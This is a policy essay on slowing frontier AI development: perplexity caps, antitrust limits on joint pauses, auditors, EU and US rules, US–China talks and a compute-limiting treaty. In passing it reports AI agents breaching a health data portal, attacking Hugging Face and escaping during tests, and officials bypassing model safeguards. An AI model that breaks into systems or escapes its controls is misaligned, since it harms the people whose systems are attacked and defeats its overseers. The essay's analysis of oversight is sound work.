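Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and models that began regularly solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76. Lower scores mean better predictions. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

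OpenAI revealed competitively useful information by publishing these scores, and a numerical limit would leave less room for argument than a vague promise. But perplexity measures only what a model gains in pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them came from later stages of training, so a limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly three years of progress.

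Scores are also hard to compare, because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. OpenAI used its own private code as the test, so outsiders can't check its figures. Embedded evaluators could help by testing every company's models on the same secret text and measuring the error per character instead of per token. They would still need other tests for abilities that a model gains after pretraining.

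IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki didn't specify the milestone or say who would verify that a company had reached it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the idea on November 30, hours after Amodei's announcement. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier developer should make the same commitment. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke it.

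Amodei wants Congress to answer such questions. His second essay proposes a law built around five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most capable models. At first, the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic makes itself wait, which may indicate how much more restraint a company will accept when its rivals have to accept it too.

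He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. If the work took five years and the lead were one year, an agreement among American companies could provide only a fifth of the time needed. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

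The dispute is largely about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If it takes months, American companies could do a lot by themselves. If it takes many years, an agreement among them would mainly be a first step towards one that included China.

### What competition law allows

A joint pause is an agreement among rivals to produce less for a time, and competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually don't weigh the benefits of agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output before condemning them. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

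The table follows Felstead's analysis of the American law.

| What developers do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each pauses by its own choice | Low | They have made no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause together | High | It looks like an agreement to restrict output |
| Each hires the same auditor and pauses when told | Uncertain | One company's failed test stops another's work, but fixed tests and an independent auditor may persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
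| They pause because a law requires it | None | They are complying with the law |
| They share test methods and incident reports | Probably low | A court would probably weigh the benefits |
| They share launch dates or planned prices | Higher | This can help rivals coordinate commercially |
| They agree to serve different customers | High | They are dividing the market |

European law is broadly similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production, technical development or investment. A joint pause could limit all three. The article exempts agreements that improve products or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only indispensable restrictions and leave substantial competition in place. Companies would have to prove that their pause met all four conditions,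 and the last could be difficult to meet if all the leading developers took part.

Felstead thinks most safety collaboration would probably survive a challenge in an American court, but that uncertainty alone may deter companies. The federal government, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and plaintiffs who win can normally collect three times their losses. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*.

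Felstead surveys several remedies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects many joint research projects from being ruled automatically illegal, and participants who notify the government can limit their liability to actual losses. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Congress could add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

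Another option is to copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information about the risks of frontier AI. The exemption would make it easier for a company to tell rivals about a failed test, but companies would need separate protection for an agreement to pause.

The government could also act without Congress. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance how it would respond to a specific proposal. The department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the general guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024. New guidance would reassure companies, although it wouldn't stop a private plaintiff from suing.

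Reinstating the old guidelines would not be enough. Under them, joint research counted as safe if at least three independent research efforts could take its place. That test makes sense for ordinary products, where customers can turn to someone outside the agreement. It is backwards for a safety pause, because three capable developers outside the agreement could each launch the dangerous system.

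Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a binding agreement, but it doesn't excuse companies for doing nothing. A company can pause on its own, publish its safety tests and give evaluators access with little legal risk.

### Does a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that will keep smaller rivals out. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape its rules for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar charge after Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules only companies with large legal teams can follow would let the leaders "close the club" behind them.

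The leading companies would also save money by slowing down. The journalist Reed Albergotti, cited by UA.News, points out that each generation of models costs more to build, so investors can see a clearer path to profit if the race eases. Ordinary cartels restrict output for the same motive, which is a good reason to let a regulator review any joint pause. Amodei's November essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

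The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are already wary of the industry. He argues that business loses power over an issue as it becomes politically important. That is reasonable in general, but some of the lobbying is still private. In October a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, and one of its chief lobbyists then promised to revise it.

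Amodei's proposals only partly fit the charge. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company that only wanted protection would be more likely to ask for one lenient national rule. He wants the rules to apply only to developers at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide where that threshold lies, so smaller companies can't yet tell whether they would have to comply.

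The effect on competition depends on the kind of rule. A safety audit costing $10 million would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one earning $50 million. A limit on the most capable models would hurt the leaders most at first, because it would stop them while others caught up. But once everyone had reached the limit, the companies with the most customers and computers would keep those advantages for as long as the limit lasted.

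Opponents of a slowdown have interests as well. Jensen Huang, who disagrees that the industry needs one, is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to train new models. Neither his interest nor Amodei's settles whether the danger is real. Legislators can address the legitimate part of the complaint by exempting small developers whose models are far from the frontier and paying for their audits when they get close.

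### Which arrangements could stop the most optimistic developer?

An arrangement reduces the curse if developers learn from one another's evidence, or if the most optimistic developer has to accept someone else's decision. Companies also need a way to check compliance, because they will have little reason to comply if they can't see whether their rivals are doing so.

| Arrangement | Pools evidence | Binds the most optimistic developer | Outsiders can check it |
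|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pauses | No | No | Mostly through the company's own reports |
| Clauses that loosen safeguards to match a rival | No | No, and its choice can spread to the others | Only if the company announces the change |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | Only after assistance begins | No | No, because the conditions are vague |
| Frontier Model Forum | Some | No | Hardly, since few details are public |
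| Contract to pause together | Yes, through notices of failed tests | Only if it signs | Yes, if an outsider runs the tests |
| Shared auditor | Yes | Only if it signs | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Not yet between companies | No, but they can publish what they find | Yes, within the limits on their access |
| Common capability limit | Only if developers share their scores | Only if it agrees | Not with OpenAI's current figures |

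The most promising arrangement would combine several of these. Evaluators from one organization could work inside every leading company, run the same core tests along with some that differ, and notify the other companies when a model failed. The companies would agree beforehand to pause when notified and to let the evaluators decide when the safeguards were good enough. They would need legal protection, but most of the other parts of the arrangement already exist in some form.

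A company that is confident in its next model has the least reason to sign an agreement to hold back. It would probably agree more readily well before a launch, when no company knows whose model will fail first and each has as much to fear from a rival's mistake as from pausing its own work.

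## What can governments, auditors and treaties add?

A developer that is confident in its model can refuse to sign an agreement with its rivals, but it can't opt out of a law. If every launch needs a public authority's approval, the most optimistic developer can apply to launch but no longer decides the outcome.

A harmful system (V* = −1) now goes ahead only if the authority and at least one of the five developers both misjudge it, as with employees who report to a regulator. That lowers the chance from 57.8% to about 9.2%, and a panel of five assessors would lower it further.

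Much of this protection disappears if developers can keep reapplying. If a developer applies five times and the authority's errors are independent each time, it would approve the harmful system at least once 57.8% of the time. The authority should therefore ask what has changed since the last refusal, and treat that refusal as evidence.

### When each country decides alone

A national authority can bind only the developers within its reach. Bostrom and colleagues noted in 2016 that if each country decides alone, the most permissive one sets the outcome for everybody. Governments then face the same unilateralist's curse that developers faced before regulation.

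The table shows the effect for systems worth −1 and +1, assuming that every country has a developer ready to launch whatever its government allows.

| Who decides | Harmful system launches somewhere | Good system launches nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| Five countries, each alone | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Two countries, each alone | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| Two countries that average their estimates | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Two countries that must both approve | 2.5% | 29.2% |

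National approval helps when it leaves the decision to a few governments instead of many companies. But it can't protect a cautious country from a permissive one if the harm crosses borders, as it already has. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Governments also have their own interests. A country with a leading AI company gets taxes, jobs and perhaps a military advantage, while many of the people at risk live elsewhere. Better evidence may not sway a government that approves a launch for those reasons.

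### What current laws allow

The European Union has some of the broadest powers. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

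Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require documents from a developer (Article 91) and, if these aren't enough, evaluate the model (Article 92), as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can also require safeguards, restrict the model's availability or have the developer withdraw it (Article 93). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

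None of this requires a developer to wait for permission. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official answered that the Commission would enforce the rules during tests only after a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

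Enforcement has been gradual. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some covered security and outside evaluation, while others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their models. By early December, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, it was planning formal investigations of both companies, according to sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg report. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' answers.

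Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. That is hard to dispute, but regulators who act mainly on companies' own warnings will give companies a reason to stop issuing them. Authorities can avoid this problem by running their own tests.

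American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports, but not the independent audits that an earlier draft included. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from January 2027, including a requirement to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Two other California bills dealt with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 offered developers some protection in injury lawsuits if a private body approved by the state's attorney general had certified their models. AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would make bad auditors easier to identify, but developers wouldn't have to hire good ones.

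| Rule | Authority gets information | Outside checks | Authority can restrict a released model | Launch needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The Commission can evaluate a model itself | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Not required | No, but it can seek fines | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Not required | No, but it can seek fines | No |
| SB 813, as introduced | Mostly through the certifier | Optional, in return for legal protection | No | No |
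| AB 1405, as introduced | About auditors | A register, but no duty to hire an auditor | No | No |

All five leave the decision to launch with the developer. They may improve that decision, because a company that has to explain its risks in public, or might pay a large fine, has reason to check its estimate of them. But a developer that sincerely believes its system is safe can complete the paperwork and launch it.

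### How Washington stopped a model without a licensing law

US law doesn't require approval before a model is launched, but the government can sometimes stop a model afterward. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access to that model and to Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

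The US government used its powers over exports to block foreign access to some of Anthropic's AI models. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) traces the order to the Commerce Department.

Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the government's order its most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

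Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way past one safeguard, and it didn't think this justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that two days earlier the company had asked for a government power to block models with unacceptable risks. A company can support such a power and still want written reasons and agreed standards. Without published evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the government prevented serious harm or overreacted.

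### What the White House accord promises

Apart from that order, the federal government has relied on cooperation. In June President Trump set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by August the government was keeping the framework private and smaller developers were unhappy about it. In September a coalition of groups asked the government to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see the framework while writing its own rules. There is a case for keeping test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass, but it doesn't apply to the standards themselves.

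On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes four layers of checks that each company promised:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
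2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The signatories will develop standards together. None of the four layers gives the auditor a veto over a launch.

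Letting companies choose their auditors can bring the curse back. If a company could show a harmful system to five auditors and use whichever one approved it, it would get approval 57.8% of the time. If a regulator assigned one auditor, it would get approval 15.9% of the time. The signatories probably won't shop around so openly, but over several years lenient auditors may keep more clients than strict ones. Assigning auditors, or at least publishing every report, would help prevent this.

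In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They would also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. These dates make the promises easier to check, though missing one carries no stated penalty.

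The Super Intelligence Force, a new task force that oversees federal policy, adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notice of incidents, and that one official will build a reporting system. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

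The government also opposes a slowdown. Trump called the accord "self-policing", and at a summit in Shenzhen in November he rejected global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, American developers still make their own decisions, though more people check their work.

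### What the United States and China have agreed

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

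Sharing test methods could help a lot even if each government kept the final decision. In the table above, two countries that average their independent estimates launch the harmful system 7.9% of the time, compared with 29.2% when each relies on its own. Public testing institutes are a natural place to start. American and British government testers have already examined a Chinese open model, Kimi K3, and a common set of tests would make their results easier to compare with Chinese ones. However, if the countries used only those tests, they would share the same blind spots.

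The incident channel has a narrower purpose. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports.

Like warnings between developers, these notices could reveal how advanced the sender's models are, so they should describe the failure without naming the model or its abilities.

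Agreed red lines would go further by naming things that no country will allow. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Red lines work well for acts that both sides consider plainly harmful, since neither gives up much by ruling them out. They work less well for gradual increases in ability, because the most optimistic government can say that its system hasn't quite reached the line.

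Prospects for a broader agreement currently look poor. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen summit produced promises of more cooperation but no breakthrough. China and the United States also disagree about international institutions. China favors a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while Trump opposes global regulation altogether.

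### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted an agreement that shows what a full treaty might contain. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model is especially powerful. Smaller runs would need monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used for AI, would have to be in a registered facility. People could keep using existing AI systems.

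The limit is so low because inspectors will miss some things. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations per second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen hidden H100s would therefore need about five years to reach 10^24 calculations. Ten such groups working together could do it in six months if the connections between them weren't slow enough to delay the work. Inspectors would therefore have to find large hidden networks but could tolerate a few small ones.

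Governments, auditors and treaty bodies could check compliance by tracking chips and inspecting data centers. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a treaty body could record each chip at the factory and follow it to its owner. Large data centers are also hard to hide, because a site with 100,000 H100s might use about 140 megawatts, which shows up in electricity contracts and cooling equipment. Inspectors could then visit registered sites and confirm that the chips were still there. If a developer had moved 1% of them elsewhere, inspectors who checked 300 at random would find at least one missing 95% of the time.

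Even if inspectors knew where the chips were, they would also need records of large training runs to check what the chips were being used for. A developer could save copies of a model at intervals, along with the data used between them, and an inspector could repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether the results matched. The developer would want this done on secure computers, because the records contain its most valuable secrets.

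Some activities would still be hard to detect:

- Chips sold before registration began may already have disappeared from view.
- A developer can rent computers in another country. On November 16 the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).
- People can improve or misuse models whose weights are already public with far less computing than it took to train them.
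- Research into more efficient methods needs few people and few chips.

More efficient methods would slowly weaken any fixed limit. If they halved the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, after four years a run of 10^24 calculations would achieve as much as one of 6.4 × 10^25 does today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research. Such a ban is much harder to verify than a chip count, and it would restrict scientists who don't intend to build superintelligence. They concede that new methods could make the agreement less effective and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

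Verification also depends on trust, which current policy is eroding. The United States already uses controls on chips to hold China back, so China may see an American proposal to track chips as another such control. China would find it easier to accept a treaty body that counted American chips by the same rules.

### Objections to giving an authority the decision

Regulators may be too slow. The Commission had not opened a formal investigation nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, and companies can release several models in that time. But an authority can act before it finishes an investigation. A law could require a short pause after a serious incident, and the pause would end automatically unless the authority produced evidence for extending it. The June order against Anthropic shows that a government can act within days, and also why it should produce its evidence soon afterward.

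Regulators may also serve the companies they regulate. An authority that gets its information and staff from the leading developers may come to see risks as they do, and the White House accord leaves those developers to write common standards. Funding the authority through a fixed levy, limiting staff moves between it and the industry, and publishing the reasons for its decisions would make capture harder. Allowing outsiders to challenge approvals would also help, because a company will always appeal when its launch is blocked, but the people put at risk by an approval usually can't.

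A more basic difficulty is that central approval makes all developers depend on the same test. This reduces the chance that any of them releases a flawed system, but makes it much more likely that they all do. In the earlier example, five developers run independent tests, each with a 30% chance of missing a shared flaw. There is an 83% chance that at least one releases a flawed system, but only a 0.2% chance that all five do. If they all rely instead on an authority's test that is equally likely to miss the flaw, both figures become 30%.

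The authority can avoid most of this by adding its test to the developers' own tests instead of replacing those tests. If a system had to pass both, the chance that at least one flawed system was released would fall to 25%, and the chance that all five were would be below 0.1%. Using several assessors with different methods would also make the authority less likely to block good systems by mistake.

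Some people worry more about abuse of this power than about errors in using it. A government that can switch off a model could do so to punish a company or to favor a friendly one. Before the June order, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. LBC reports that the dispute had been easing, and its account doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but the company had reason to wonder whether it was. A safer arrangement would keep the authority to switch off models separate from the military and other government customers, require written reasons, and let a court review them quickly.

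A single state can spoil an international agreement by refusing to join or by cheating. Critics at the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argue that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a good argument against halting alone, but a treaty could be written to take effect only once both countries had joined. Most other countries couldn't train a frontier model without imported chips, so members could limit the danger from a country that stayed out by refusing to sell it chips.

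A treaty could also promise every member a share in the benefits of any superintelligence that is eventually built safely, since a pause is easier to sustain when countries that lose the race still benefit. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI, but much of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls. Trump's position in November suggests that public concern has not yet changed the policy of the US government, whose participation matters most.
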